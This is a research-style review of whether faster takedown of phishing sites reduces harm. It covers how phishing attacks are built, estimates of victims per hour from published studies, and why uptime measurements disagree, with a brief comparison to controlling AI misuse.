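# Does faster takedown reduce harm when adversaries adapt? Evidence from phishing research

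## How a phishing attack works and what takedown can change

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted organisation, such as a bank or a parcel service, to get people's passwords, card numbers or other personal details. Mass phishing mostly uses phishing sites, which are web pages that imitate the organisation's own. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that gathers reports from its member companies and the public, counted 1,069,681 attacks from April to June in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Phishing also targets organisations. Attackers used it to gain initial access in just over half of the incidents that the security company Cisco Talos investigated from March to June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

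The standard response is takedown. Defenders ask the host (the company whose servers hold the site) to delete it, or ask the registrar (the company that sold the domain name) to suspend the name. Phishers then put up new sites, so the effect of a faster takedown depends partly on what they do next.

### One attack from start to finish

The unpaid-toll scam is a typical recent attack. Drivers in the United States get a text message with a fake bill in the name of a state tollway authority, with a link to a phishing site.

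A phisher first needs a web address, and picks one that resembles the real one, perhaps with a swapped letter or an added word like "login". The Domain Name System (DNS) maps a name such as example.com to the numerical address of a server. For each ending, such as .com or .top, an organisation called a registry keeps the master list of names, and registrars sell those names to the public. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the newer endings cost as little as $1 a name, and that some registrars check so little that a phisher can buy names in bulk under invented identities. *Phishing Landscape 2025* (Interisle, 2025) found that 65% of a sample of 37,000 toll-scam domains came through a single Chinese registrar.

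Phishers usually buy the domains they use. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* lists 3.10 million phishing domains for the year to April 2026 and classes 2.30 million of them (74%) as maliciously registered, meaning that someone bought them for the attack. The split is an inference from clues such as the domain's age and wording. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) count every phishing domain without signs of malicious purchase as compromised, meaning that an attacker broke into a legitimate site. A phisher can also open a free account with a web-hosting service and use the service's domain, which mail filters trust. Strutt and Piscitello note that some of these services now include AI tools that build a near-copy of a company's page with a working login form. At this stage, the registrar, the registry or the hosting service can prevent the attack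 by refusing the customer.

The phisher then needs a web page. Most phishers install a phishing kit, which is ready-made software that needs no technical knowledge, or rent one from a phishing service that also provides hosting and support. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed a year of attacks on the customers of one large financial company and inspected the most successful sites by hand. All of those sites used cloaking, in which the server checks each visitor's network address and browser and shows a harmless page or an error to anything that resembles a security scanner. A host that scans its own servers can find a kit before the first victim arrives, but cloaking is meant to make that hard.

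The phisher then sends the lures by email, text message, social media or phone. Mail providers can filter the emails. Phishers also obstruct this filtering, usually with a link that passes through one or more other addresses before it reaches the phishing site. Oest and colleagues found that only 3.99% of the reported emails they could match to a site contained the address of the final page.

When someone follows the link, the browser checks the address against a blocklist of known bad addresses and shows a warning if it finds a match. Otherwise the victim sees a convincing copy of the real site and fills in the form. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) explains that the details usually go straight to a webmail account or into a file on the server that the phisher collects later. Two of the large attacks that Oest and colleagues examined instead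 relayed the company's real pages live and intercepted whatever the victim typed, which defeats most forms of two-factor login. After collecting the details, many phishing sites forward the victim to the genuine website so that nothing seems wrong.

From that moment takedown can no longer help this victim, because the password has left the site. The impersonated bank can still help by locking the account or stopping a payment, and it often has some time to do so. Oest and colleagues found that fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the victim's visit, though the earliest came within an hour. The phisher may empty the account or sell the details to someone who will. The money often travels through mules, people whom criminals recruit to receive it and pass it on. The credentials of about 64% of the defrauded customers also turned up in a public dump, on average a week after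 the visit.

Eventually the site goes offline, either because a host or registrar takes it down or because the phisher abandons it. But a site that seems to be offline may still be running. Several of the sites in *Sunrise to Sunset* showed visitors they suspected of being investigators a fake notice that the domain had already been suspended. Others had moved to a new subdomain or folder by the time browsers began to block the old address.

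Police can step in at any point by arresting a gang or seizing its domains. Moore and Clayton argued that police rarely prioritize what looks like hundreds of small, unrelated attacks, even when a few people are behind most of them.

### Removing, suspending and blocking

"Takedown" covers both removing a page and suspending a domain. Blocking is a separate measure, since the site stays up.

| Measure | Who carries it out | What stops | What can survive |
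|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the page | The host, or the owner of a hacked site | The page on that server | The domain, which a phisher who owns it can point at another server |
| Suspending the domain | The registrar or the registry | The name, with all its subdomains and email | The page on its server, which visitors may still reach by numerical address |
| Blocking the address | Browser makers, mail providers, internet providers | Access for users of that browser, mailbox or network | The site, for everyone else |

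The best takedown measure depends on how the phisher built the attack. In 2007 Moore and Clayton studied a gang known as "rock-phish", which ran many domains over a shared pool of hacked machines. When a host cleaned one machine, the domains switched to another. Suspending a domain worked, but often only after most of a day, because internet providers keep copies of recent DNS answers. The domain holder sets how long those copies last. A phisher who chooses a long period keeps the site reachable for some hours after suspension, but can't switch servers quickly.

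Suspension is also blunt, because a registry can act only on a whole domain. Registries hold no web pages and so cannot delete one, as the gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group's *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021) points out. Besides suspending a domain, they can lock it against transfer or redirect it, which is how a police "this page has been seized" notice appears. Deleting the domain works less well than suspending it, since the phisher can register it again.

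Suspending a whole domain does no harm if someone bought it last week to imitate a bank, but it can do a great deal if the domain belongs to a hacked site. ICANN's *Advisory* on the duties of registrars gives an example of each. ICANN coordinates the domain name system, and since April 2024 its contracts have required registrars to act promptly on evidence of phishing. In the first example, a new customer's five-day-old domain shows nothing but a bank's login screen, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the second, a phishing page is on one franchisee's section of a car dealership's three-year-old domain. Suspension would cut off the company's email and every other franchisee, so the registrar asks the company to clean up the page within three business days. ICANN stresses that these times are illustrations and sets no fixed deadline, but both are longer than the 21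 hours that Oest and colleagues measured between the first and last victim of an average attack.

Nobody can order all these companies to act together. According to ICANN's security advisory committee (SSAC, 2021), a provider can act only as far as its terms of service allow, unless a court or other authority in its own country steps in, and abusers look for providers that enforce their terms loosely. Most hosts have no contract with ICANN. Takedown therefore depends largely on requests. A bank, a contractor or a public body such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds a site and notifies the host or owner. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* describes the British government's service this way.

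Blocking a phishing site doesn't require the consent of the phisher's suppliers, but someone still has to find the site first. Under a British scheme called Share and Defend, the NCSC passes lists of harmful domains to internet providers, which add them to their DNS filters so that a customer who taps a link to one never connects (outlined in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*).

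### The arithmetic of harm

The damage from phishing over some period is a product:

total harm = number of attacks × victims per attack × loss per victim

In this equation, an attack is one phishing site and the lures that lead to it, victims are the people who hand over usable details, and the last two terms are averages. These definitions make the equation true by construction. It explains nothing by itself, but it shows that a measure must change at least one of the terms to work.

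Moore and Clayton made this kind of estimate for ordinary phishing sites aimed at banks. They extrapolated from eight weeks of data to 9,347 sites a year, and assumed 30 victims per site and a loss of $572 per victim, a figure from the research firm Gartner. This gave a total of about $160 million a year. They called their inputs "rather fuzzy". For example, the estimate of 30 victims per site rests on usable daily statistics from only twenty sites and a check of 414 form entries, about half of which were obvious fakes.

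Faster takedown reduces the number of victims per attack, since fewer people reach the page before it disappears. Moore and Clayton had good evidence for this. Many sites kept drawing responses until the day they were removed, including a fake PayPal page on the Niger Water Basin Authority's website that drew them for a month and a half.

Phishers can respond by raising any of the terms. They can launch more attacks, bring the number of victims per attack back up with better cloaking or by sending lures faster, or take more from each person. The most successful sites in Oest and colleagues' data asked for identity documents and selfies as well as passwords. Victims who loaded more pages than average on a phishing site and then returned to the company's real website were ten times as likely to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal later.

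Suppose, using invented numbers, that phishers run 1,000 attacks a month, with 30 victims per attack and a loss of $500 per victim, for a total of $15 million. Defenders then halve the time to removal, and victims per attack fall to 15. If nothing else changes, the total loss also halves. If phishers respond by running 2,000 attacks, the loss returns to $15 million, and at 2,500 attacks it reaches $18.75 million, a quarter more than before. In that last case, defenders could still truthfully report two and a half times as many takedowns, each in half the time. Whether real phishers can expand this much is an empirical question that depends on how cheaply and quickly they can replace a lost site.

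Defenders tend to report their success in those units. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) says that the company carried out 1.2 million takedowns for the NCSC in a year, and that more than half of phishing addresses were gone within an hour. It also says that Britain's share of the world's phishing addresses fell from 5% in 2016 to 1–2%. That fall may well reflect good work, but it could also have happened because phishers moved to foreign servers, from which they can reach British victims just as easily.

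Another weakness of median removal time is that it gives every site equal weight. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the victims. Defenders could sharply lower the median by removing all the other sites within minutes, but this would protect at most 11% of victims.

Counts of attacks are hardly more reliable. The Cybercrime Information Center recorded 1.96 million attacks in the year to April 2025 and 4.25 million in the following year, but the number of reports it collected nearly doubled over the same period. APWG (2026) recorded almost no change, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. The security company Zscaler, whose figures appear in Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns*, recorded declines of roughly 20% in both years. The sources cover different periods and use different methods, and small differences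 in how people report phishing also affect the counts. For example, APWG mentions that some mail systems now stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it because the systems treat the forwarded message as dangerous.

What counts as one attack can also change. The rock-phish gang put a different address in each email, so 18,680 reports in Moore and Clayton's data referred to only 421 distinct sites. Moore and Clayton also cite the British payments association APACS, which reported that phishing attacks rose 726% between 2005 and 2006 while losses rose 44%. They thought inflated attack counts were a more likely explanation than a real drop in loss per attack, which would have been more than four fifths in a year. Showing that faster takedown reduced harm would require data on victims or losses from all attacks, including those that moved elsewhere, before and after takedown sped up.

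### The parallel with AI misuse

Companies that offer AI models face a similar choice. Phishers already use AI. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) describes phishing services that sell subscriptions bundling kits with AI-powered workflows. An AI company can ban an abuser after detecting the misuse, which resembles takedown, since the abuser may open another account or turn to another model. Or it can restrict the model and access to it beforehand, through trained refusals, misuse filters, identity checks or limited release, which resembles limiting who may buy a domain. Norway's .no registry, for instance, verifies identity and caps the number of domains per holder, and speakers in Digital Watch's *WS #280 the DNS Trust Horizon Safeguarding Digital Identity* credited this policy with reducing abuse. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) also reports less phishing under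 country-code domains with strict customer checks, though this is a correlation. The comparison between domains and models is a hypothesis that still has to be tested against evidence on AI accounts and models. It fails in at least one respect, because a phishing site stops collecting passwords when it is taken down, while a banned user keeps whatever text or code the model has already produced.

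## How many victims each extra hour costs

Counting a phishing site's victims is much harder than measuring how long the site stays up, which a program can do by loading the page every half hour until it disappears. The phisher has the stolen details, the impersonated company sees only what happens on its own accounts, and researchers can't ethically run a real phishing site to see who falls for it. The few studies that observed victims mostly exploited something the phishers had overlooked.

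### Estimates from logs left in the open

In 2007 many hacked web servers ran Webalizer, a program that publishes daily counts of visits to each page. Moore and Clayton collected these counts for 144 phishing sites. They looked for hits on the confirmation page that appears after a victim submits the form, and converted hits into people using the ratio of visitors to hits on the site's entry page. Only twenty sites gave usable daily figures. Many of the others disappeared after a single reading or had no clear confirmation page. On average, 21 people reached the confirmation page on the day of the first report, and 15 on the day after.

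Some people who submitted details to phishing sites typed nonsense. To estimate how many, Moore and Clayton read 414 entries from a few sites where the phisher had saved the stolen details in files that anyone could open. They judged 200 plausible; the rest had names like "Die Spammer". They therefore halved their counts of submissions, which gave about 18 victims for a site removed within a day of the first report and about 8 more for each further day.

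An ordinary site stayed up for about 61 hours on average, which is 37 hours beyond the first day. The estimate for an average site is therefore:

18 + 8 × (37 ÷ 24) ≈ 30 victims

Multiplying this by 9,347 bank sites a year and Gartner's $572 per victim gives the annual loss of about $160 million mentioned earlier. The rock-phish gang left no logs, but it sent so much of the spam that Moore and Clayton assumed it stole at least as much, for a total of at least $320 million. Gartner's figures implied that Americans alone lost $2 billion. Moore and Clayton attributed the difference to rough approximations in both estimates and to thefts by other means, such as malware.

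The study did not estimate the loss from each extra hour, but its figures imply one. At 8 victims a day, an extra hour adds a third of a victim per site, or about $190 in losses. Shortening the mean life of all 9,347 sites by an hour would save about $1.8 million a year, assuming that the daily rate is constant and that phishers don't respond. Removing every site within a day of the first report would reduce the average from 30 victims per site to 18, a cut of 40%.

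The rate of 8 a day is uncertain, though. Average responses fell to 5 on the second day after the report and jumped to 25 on the third. Moore and Clayton left out one site with missing data that had drawn more than 500 responses in a single day, and including it would have at least roughly doubled that day's average. The count also starts on the day of the first report, so it excludes anyone who fell for the site on an earlier day.

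A later experiment produced much lower numbers. For *PhishEye*, Han, Kheir and Balzarotti (2016) set up a honeypot, a server with deliberate security holes, and phishers installed hundreds of phishing kits on it. The researchers tracked each visitor from arrival to form, and their software replaced whatever the visitor typed with random data so that the phishers got nothing useful. Over five months, 127 of the kits drew 2,468 potential victims, and the rest drew none. Of those potential victims, 215 (9%) submitted something, an average of fewer than two per kit across the 127.

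Han and colleagues think earlier studies counted too many victims. They saw a rush of visits whenever a site appeared on a public blocklist, mostly from security companies, university researchers and curious people. Moore and Clayton had allowed for fake entries, but they applied the same discount to every day. If fake entries cluster after a site becomes publicly known, their estimate of 8 victims a day, which is used to calculate the harm from a slow takedown, is too high. But Han and colleagues discarded anyone who behaved like a researcher, and they acknowledge that this may have removed some real victims.

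### How many victims come before detection

Oest and colleagues worked with far more data. They searched one financial company's traffic records from October 2018 to September 2019 for addresses that matched known phishing sites. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts from the real company's servers, or send victims to its real website afterwards. In both cases, the victim's browser contacts the company and usually passes on the address of the phishing page.

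After removing false matches, the researchers had 19.4 million records. About 3.8 million came from crawlers, programs that scan the web automatically. Another 4.8 million came from known visitors, meaning browsers that the company recognized from an earlier visit and could link to a customer's account. The remaining 10.8 million probably included many more potential victims, but the company couldn't identify them. The 4.8 million are recorded events, and one person could cause several, although the paper's abstract calls them "victims". The company did not allow the number of people to be published.

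The method covered about 39% of the phishing hostnames known to target this company. It cannot detect a site that keeps its own copy of every image and never links back. The results also describe only one brand's customers.

Oest and colleagues measured time from detection, when the site's address first appeared in a phishing-report list kept by APWG or the company. They counted a known visitor as a victim only if the visitor's account was later broken into or had a fraudulent transaction.

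| Event | Average time |
|---|---|
| First test visit, probably by the phisher | 9 hours 42 minutes before detection |
| First victim's visit | 8 hours 44 minutes before detection |
| Last victim's visit | 12 hours 26 minutes after detection |

About 63% of the victims came before detection and about 38% after it. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

This limits how much harm faster takedown could have prevented. If every site had vanished as soon as it was detected, but detection came no sooner, only the victims who came after detection would have escaped, a little over a third of the total. By the previous section's arithmetic, victims per attack would fall to about 62% of their former level, and phishers could make up the loss by launching about 60% more attacks of the same kind. This limit applies only to improvements on the practice of 2018 and 2019. Existing takedowns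 and browser warnings had presumably already protected other people, who don't appear in the data because they never became victims.

Faster detection could help more than faster removal. Victims arrived at an average rate of about 7% of the total per hour before detection and about 3% per hour afterwards. This suggests that finding a site an hour sooner would spare about twice as many people as removing it an hour sooner, though the calculation is rough because it spreads the victims evenly over each period. Reports from the public are unlikely to speed up detection. In the same study, the first user to report a phishing email did so an average of 9.6 hours after the first copy arrived, by which time most of the victims had visited the site.

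The honeypot gives an independent check, although Han and colleagues timed detection by two public blocklists and counted everyone they considered a potential victim, including people who typed nothing. For 62% of the kits, at least three quarters of these people had already visited by the first listing, so removing the sites at that moment would have spared at most a quarter of them. For another 27%, the listing came before a quarter of the visitors had arrived, so immediate removal could have spared most of them. An average ceiling of about a third can therefore combine two very different groups of sites.

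More recent data point the same way, though they concern other kinds of fraud. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive*, Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues (2025) studied fake shops, bogus investment schemes and similar scams using 2023 browsing records from 25 million devices belonging to a security company's customers. On average, a scam domain received 58.6% of its visits on its first active day. The median delay before a domain appeared in one of the researchers' two lists of scams was also one day. But the 58.6% average gives every domain equal weight, including those with a single visit, which count as having received 100% of their traffic on the first day. The share could be much lower for the domains that attract the most people.

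Most visitors to a phishing site don't become victims. In Oest and colleagues' data, 7.42% of known visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction. They consider this a lower bound, because their method can't show which of the unidentified visitors became victims. The figure is close to the 9% of honeypot visitors who submitted something. heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages* describes an investigation by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK into a text-message phishing network. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, people clicked the network's links 13 million times, and 884,000 people entered card details, or about 7 per 100 clicks. The three percentages measure different things (fraud, form submissions and card entries per click), but their similarity suggests that traffic is a reasonable proxy for victims.

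The Darcula figures also work out to roughly 170 new victims an hour across the whole network. No single site in the studies above shows harm on that scale, and taking one site down an hour sooner would hardly change the overall rate.

### Whether old sites still catch people

Removing a week-old phishing site might be pointless if nearly all its victims come on the first day. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern tested this by checking whether phishers were still advertising their older sites. They took all the phishing sites first reported in the last week of September 2008 and searched seven months of spam, collected by the email-security company IronPort, for links to them.

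They separated ordinary sites from "fast-flux" ones. Fast-flux refined the rock-phish method by pointing the phisher's domain to a constantly changing set of hacked computers, which relayed visitors to a hidden server. The week's reports included 4,084 ordinary sites and 120 fast-flux domains. About a tenth of the ordinary sites appeared in the spam collection, compared with 103 of the 120 fast-flux domains, probably because IronPort's collection was more likely to miss small campaigns.

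Phishers sent most of their spam on the first day of a campaign, 53% for ordinary sites and 85% for fast-flux domains. Only 3% of the spam for ordinary sites went out more than a day after detection. But among sites still up after a week, phishers sent fresh spam for 35% of the ordinary ones and 75% of the fast-flux ones before removal. They sent none for the few sites that lasted more than a month.

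The higher of those percentages is sometimes applied too widely. *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (2009), a post by one of the researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives 75% as the figure for all phishing sites. It also contradicts the paper by saying that about 60% of sites still alive after a month were still being advertised in spam. The post repeats an earlier estimate that long-lived sites caused roughly $330 million of harm a year. The spam data make it more likely that these sites did some harm, but they can't confirm the amount because they measure emails, not victims.

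An old site can also catch people without new lures. Oest and colleagues noticed that a day after detection, visits by victims were again growing faster than the number of emails sent, and concluded that people were following links in old messages. Someone who opens a phishing email two days late is safe only if a warning appears or the site is gone by then.

However, victims stop arriving even if the server keeps running. Han and colleagues left the kits online for the whole study, and the middle 90% of visits fell within about eight days on average. New victims stopped visiting once enough blocklists and browser tools had listed the address. In the four busiest cases they plotted, most people came in one short burst, although one site had a second burst 70 hours after the first, probably because the phisher had sent another batch of lures. Removing that site between the two bursts would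 have protected everyone in the second, but after the same delay at the other three, nearly all the victims would already have visited.

Takedown can also waste a phisher's effort. In the 2008 data, 35% of the spam campaigns for ordinary sites were still sending messages more than a day after the site was gone. Messages sent after removal made up only 4% of the total volume, so the benefit was small, but anyone who clicked a link in one found no site there. Fast-flux operators were more careful and sent almost nothing after losing a domain.

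### Why an average hour is misleading

Even within the largest tenth of the attacks in Oest and colleagues' data, which drew 89% of the known-visitor traffic, a few dominated. The largest twentieth of all attacks drew 78%, and the twenty largest accounted for almost a quarter by themselves. These also differed enormously from one another, as a selection shows:

| Rank by traffic | Duration | Known-visitor events | Average per day |
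|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 days | 145,306 | 560 |
| 2 | 27 days | 115,616 | 4,329 |
| 4 | 4 days | 82,636 | 20,487 |
| 10 | 1 day | 49,627 | 49,627 |
| 17 | 145 days | 30,853 | 213 |

The tenth-largest campaign drew over 200 times as much traffic per hour as the seventeenth. The tenth was already over by the second day, so a takedown then would have had no effect. A second-day takedown of the largest campaign could have prevented nearly all its traffic, unless most of it came at the very start.

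These campaigns lasted much longer than the average attack's 21 hours because the researchers grouped addresses differently. For the table, they counted all the addresses on one domain as a single campaign, or all those on one hostname if the phisher used a free hosting service. By this measure, the average campaign lasted 13.5 days. The twenty largest each used between 6 and 90 reported addresses, as phishers moved from one folder or subdomain to the next.

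The ceiling of about a third therefore applies to action against one address at a time. Disabling the whole domain when the first address was found would also have stopped the later ones, and might have spared many more people. But it would often have taken a legitimate site offline too, because eight of the twenty largest campaigns, including the top two, ran on hacked domains.

The concentration of victims on a few sites also helps explain why the early estimates differ so much. If attacks in 2007 were as unequal as in 2019, a random sample of twenty sites had a more than one in three chance of including none of the largest 5%, which had most of the victims. A sample with one or two of those sites would give a far higher average. Neither Moore and Clayton's 30 victims per site nor the honeypot's average of fewer than two is a safe basis for estimating the number of victims worldwide.

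The other data show the same pattern. Of the scam domains that Kotzias and colleagues studied, 77% received visits from fewer than ten internet addresses, and 0.9% received visits from a thousand or more. In the 2008 spam data, fast-flux attacks accounted for 3% of the phishing sites but 68% of the spam. Dividing the spam by total uptime gives about 215 recorded messages per hour for fast-flux domains and about 48 for ordinary sites. If people were equally likely to respond to messages from both, fast-flux domains drew more than four times as many responses per hour as ordinary sites.

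A defender with limited staff would therefore do better to find the busiest sites first than to speed up every removal equally. The number of reports is a poor guide, since one campaign can use dozens of addresses. The impersonated company's traffic records are a better guide, because a large attack causes a sudden rise in requests from an unfamiliar domain. Oest and colleagues used these spikes to identify the most successful sites while they were still running. They also gave the company records of tens of thousands of visits by known users so that it could secure their accounts, and the company adopted the system permanently. The method works only when the phishing page contacts the real site, which a phisher can avoid by copying the images.

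## How long phishing sites stay up

Few studies could observe victims, so most takedown research measures uptime, or how long a phishing site stays reachable. Researchers take a feed of newly reported addresses, have a program visit each one repeatedly, and use a rule to decide when a site is dead. The feed, the unit of analysis and the rule all affect the result, and published figures range from about an hour to almost four months.

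Moore and Clayton took phishing site addresses from PhishTank, a public site where volunteers submit and check phishing reports, and loaded every page twice an hour. They counted a site as dead once the server returned a "not found" error or the page changed significantly, since the phishing pages they saw in 2007 never changed while in use. When a server failed to respond, they kept trying for at least 48 hours. The 1,695 ordinary sites they tracked lasted a mean of 61.69 hours and a median of 19.52 hours after the report, with one staying up for over seventeen weeks.

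### What a median leaves out

Moore and Clayton found that these lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the lifetimes follow the familiar bell curve. Two numbers define it: μ, the average of the logarithms, and σ, their standard deviation. With lifetimes in hours, the best fit was μ = 3.011 and σ = 1.467, which gives:

median = e^μ = e^3.011 ≈ 20 hours

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^(3.011 + 1.076) ≈ 60 hours

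Both are close to the measured values. The median depends only on μ, but the mean also grows with σ. A wide spread produces some extremely long lifetimes, and short lifetimes can't offset them because no lifetime can be less than zero.

Lognormal curves often arise when many independent factors multiply together. Moore and Clayton suggest that removal works this way, because it depends on someone detecting the site, on whether the host is used to removing such pages, and on whether the bank knows the local police. This is plausible, but a good fit can't prove it, since other processes produce similar curves.

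The fitted curve also implies that the half of sites that come down soonest account for about 7% of the total hours phishing sites spend online, while the slowest tenth account for about 57%.

Defenders can meet a target for the median lifetime of phishing sites while barely reducing the total time sites spend online. Suppose the target is ten hours. Defenders could halve the median and meet the target by removing, at the ten-hour mark, the 19% of sites that would otherwise have lasted between 10 and 20 hours, but the total time online would fall by only 1.4%. If they instead removed every site that reached the age of one week, they would remove 7.5% of sites and cut the total by 30%, but the median wouldn't change.

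Both results assume the 2007 curve and treat every hour online as equally harmful. Treating the hours equally makes the second policy look better than it is, because most victims come early. Even so, removing the sites that survive longest does not help defenders meet a median target.

### Five hours or eleven days

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of uptime. It took 286,237 addresses from APWG's feed over five months and checked each one every 30 minutes until it failed three checks in a row. The mean lifetime was 54.04 hours and the median was 5.46 hours. The median was 1.76 hours for fake US Postal Service sites and 8.68 hours for fake Facebook sites.

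The mean is less reliable than the median. The crawler visited each address 9.58 times on average, which at two visits an hour covers less than five hours. A mean of 54 hours would require more than a hundred visits. The paper also gives separate means for the sites that Google's blocklist caught (55.89 hours) and the rest (35.96 hours). Weighted by the number of sites in each group, these average about 40 hours, not 54. For most of the ten main brands, the longest recorded lifetime was close to 31 days, which suggests that monitoring usually stopped after about a month. Such a cutoff would instead make the mean too low, but it would not change the median.

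Lim and colleagues reported a much longer average of 11.5 days after detection. They used zone files, which are published copies of a registry's list of active names, and recorded the last day each domain appeared. They describe the domains as "accessible" throughout, but a zone file shows only that the name exists, so the phishing page may have disappeared long before.

Both results can therefore be true. Suppose a host deletes a fake parcel page four hours after the first report, and the registrar suspends the domain twelve days later. Lee and colleagues would record about four hours, and Lim and colleagues twelve days. About 27% of the domains that Lee and colleagues examined for causes ended with a "page not found" error, which doesn't appear in a zone file. Another 67% ended with a DNS failure, meaning the name no longer led to a server. Even then, the domain may remain in the zone file,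 because a hosting service can delete a customer's subdomain and keep its own domain running. Lim and colleagues excluded the domains of large hosting platforms, while Lee and colleagues kept the pages on them.

The 11.5-day average is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Domains containing a brand name, 36% of the sample, lasted 19.9 days on average, and random-looking names, another 28%, lasted 14.8 days. For the overall average to be 11.5 days, the remaining domains would have had to last only about half a day on average, even though they include hacked domains whose owners had good reason to keep them. The averages may cover different subsets of the domains.

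Zone files also miss the shortest-lived domains because registries usually publish the files only once a day. *DarkDNS* (2024) identified 42,358 domains that were registered and removed without appearing in these daily copies. Leaving such domains out makes the average lifetime look longer.

The choice of domains can also lower the figure. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of about an hour from a domain's appearance on a blocklist to its suspension. But it included only domains that a registrar or registry suspended within a month, so the average leaves out domains that were suspended later or not at all.

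At the other extreme, *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found a median lifetime of 118 days for 5,854 domains in British scam texts, partly because scammers re-register the same names. A review, *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), says phishing domains often survive less than 24 hours. That may well be true of a single page, but a domain can outlast many pages, as it did in the large campaigns against one financial company.

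### What the clock misses

Most uptime studies measure from when a site is reported. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people may visit a site before then, but call this period "minimal", citing the study of the financial company's traffic. But in that study, the first victim visited a site almost nine hours before it was detected, on average. If the delay was similar for fake Postal Service sites, the typical one collected details for far longer before it entered the feed than afterwards.

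Slow detection can even make uptime look better. Suppose a site goes live at midnight and the phisher abandons it at 8 p.m. that day. If it is reported at 10 a.m., its measured uptime is ten hours. If it is reported at 6 p.m., its measured uptime is only two hours, although the site did the same harm.

Some sites are already gone when researchers first check them. Moore and Clayton left these out because they couldn't tell a removed phishing site from a mistyped address. They reduced 15,030 reports of ordinary phishing to 1,695 sites, mostly by merging duplicates but also by dropping many dead sites. If 30% of all reported sites were already gone at the first check (an invented figure), counting them as zero hours would lower the median of the 2007 curve from 20 hours to about 9, even though no site was removed faster. In *DarkDNS*, 94% of the short-lived domains that blocklists flagged as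 malicious were blocklisted only after they had been deleted, so at least some of the sites that studies drop are real.

Cloaking creates a different problem because it can make a live site look dead to a crawler. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes live sites that answered scanners with an "access forbidden" error, and *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 phishing kits. Lee and colleagues disguised their crawler as an ordinary browser, and only 1.3% of their addresses ended with an "access forbidden" error. But that figure would not include sites that showed the crawler a fake "not found" page, which would look the same as a real one. They also report that 3.2% of addresses came back online after three failed checks.

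Crawlers can also count a phishing site as alive after it has been taken down. Security companies sometimes redirect a seized domain to a harmless server of their own, a practice called sinkholing, and a crawler that checks only whether a page loads cannot detect the change.

The half-hourly checks also explain why, in *7 Days Later*, sites whose appearance changed more than a hundred times had a median life of 17 days, against 1.93 hours for those that changed once. A crawler that checks twice an hour needs at least two days to see a hundred changes, so only long-lived sites could enter the first group, whether or not the changes helped them. Lee and colleagues conclude instead that frequent changes help a site survive.

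### Who ends a site

Even a perfect measurement of uptime wouldn't show who took a site offline. The clearest evidence that phishers often do it themselves comes from a 2021 study on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site. Researchers loaded each of 5,307 phishing links every two hours for 30 days. A quarter were inactive within 13 hours and half within 94 hours, but 28.6% were still active at the end.

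Pages on hosting services disappeared fastest, half of them within 24 hours. Kaspersky attributes this to free trials, which let a phisher abandon a page when the trial runs out and open another. A host could therefore appear to be fast at takedown merely because phishers use it for disposable pages. Pages on domains created before June 2015 lasted longest, with half still active after 688 hours. Most of these were old websites that phishers had hacked, often ones their owners no longer maintained.

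The error that a dead site returns only partly indicates why it went down. A registrar can suspend a domain, but a phisher can also delete its DNS records, and Lee and colleagues list removal by phishers among the likely reasons for missing pages. Kaspersky attributes the many DNS failures among cheap domains to phishers not renewing them. Non-renewal can't explain most disappearances within 30 days of registration, because a registration normally lasts a year. *DarkDNS* treats such early disappearances as probable removals by the registrar. A missing domain is therefore better evidence of takedown than a missing page.

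Short lifetimes for a particular brand are just as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues interpret the 1.76-hour median lifetime of fake Postal Service sites as a sign of a fast, aggressive strategy by phishers. But Lim and colleagues found that blocklists also caught domains imitating the Postal Service unusually early, and suggest closer monitoring may be the reason.

### Whether defenders have become faster

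The medians from 2007 and 2025 suggest a large improvement, a 72% fall from 19.52 hours to 5.46, but other measurements make the trend less convincing. APWG used to publish uptimes every half-year, and CircleID's *A Bad Year for Phishing* (2014) reports APWG's figures for the second half of 2013.

| Source | What it counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, 2007 | Sites alive at the first check, duplicates merged | 61.7 hours | 19.5 hours |
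| CircleID, late 2013 | Phishing attacks in APWG's survey | 28 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Securelist, 2021 | One link per subdomain | Unknown, as 28.6% outlived the study | 94 hours |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Every reported address | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |

Kaspersky's median is almost five times the 2007 median. Takedown is unlikely to have slowed that much by 2021 and then become seventeen times faster by the time of Lee and colleagues' study, so differences in method must account for much of the variation.

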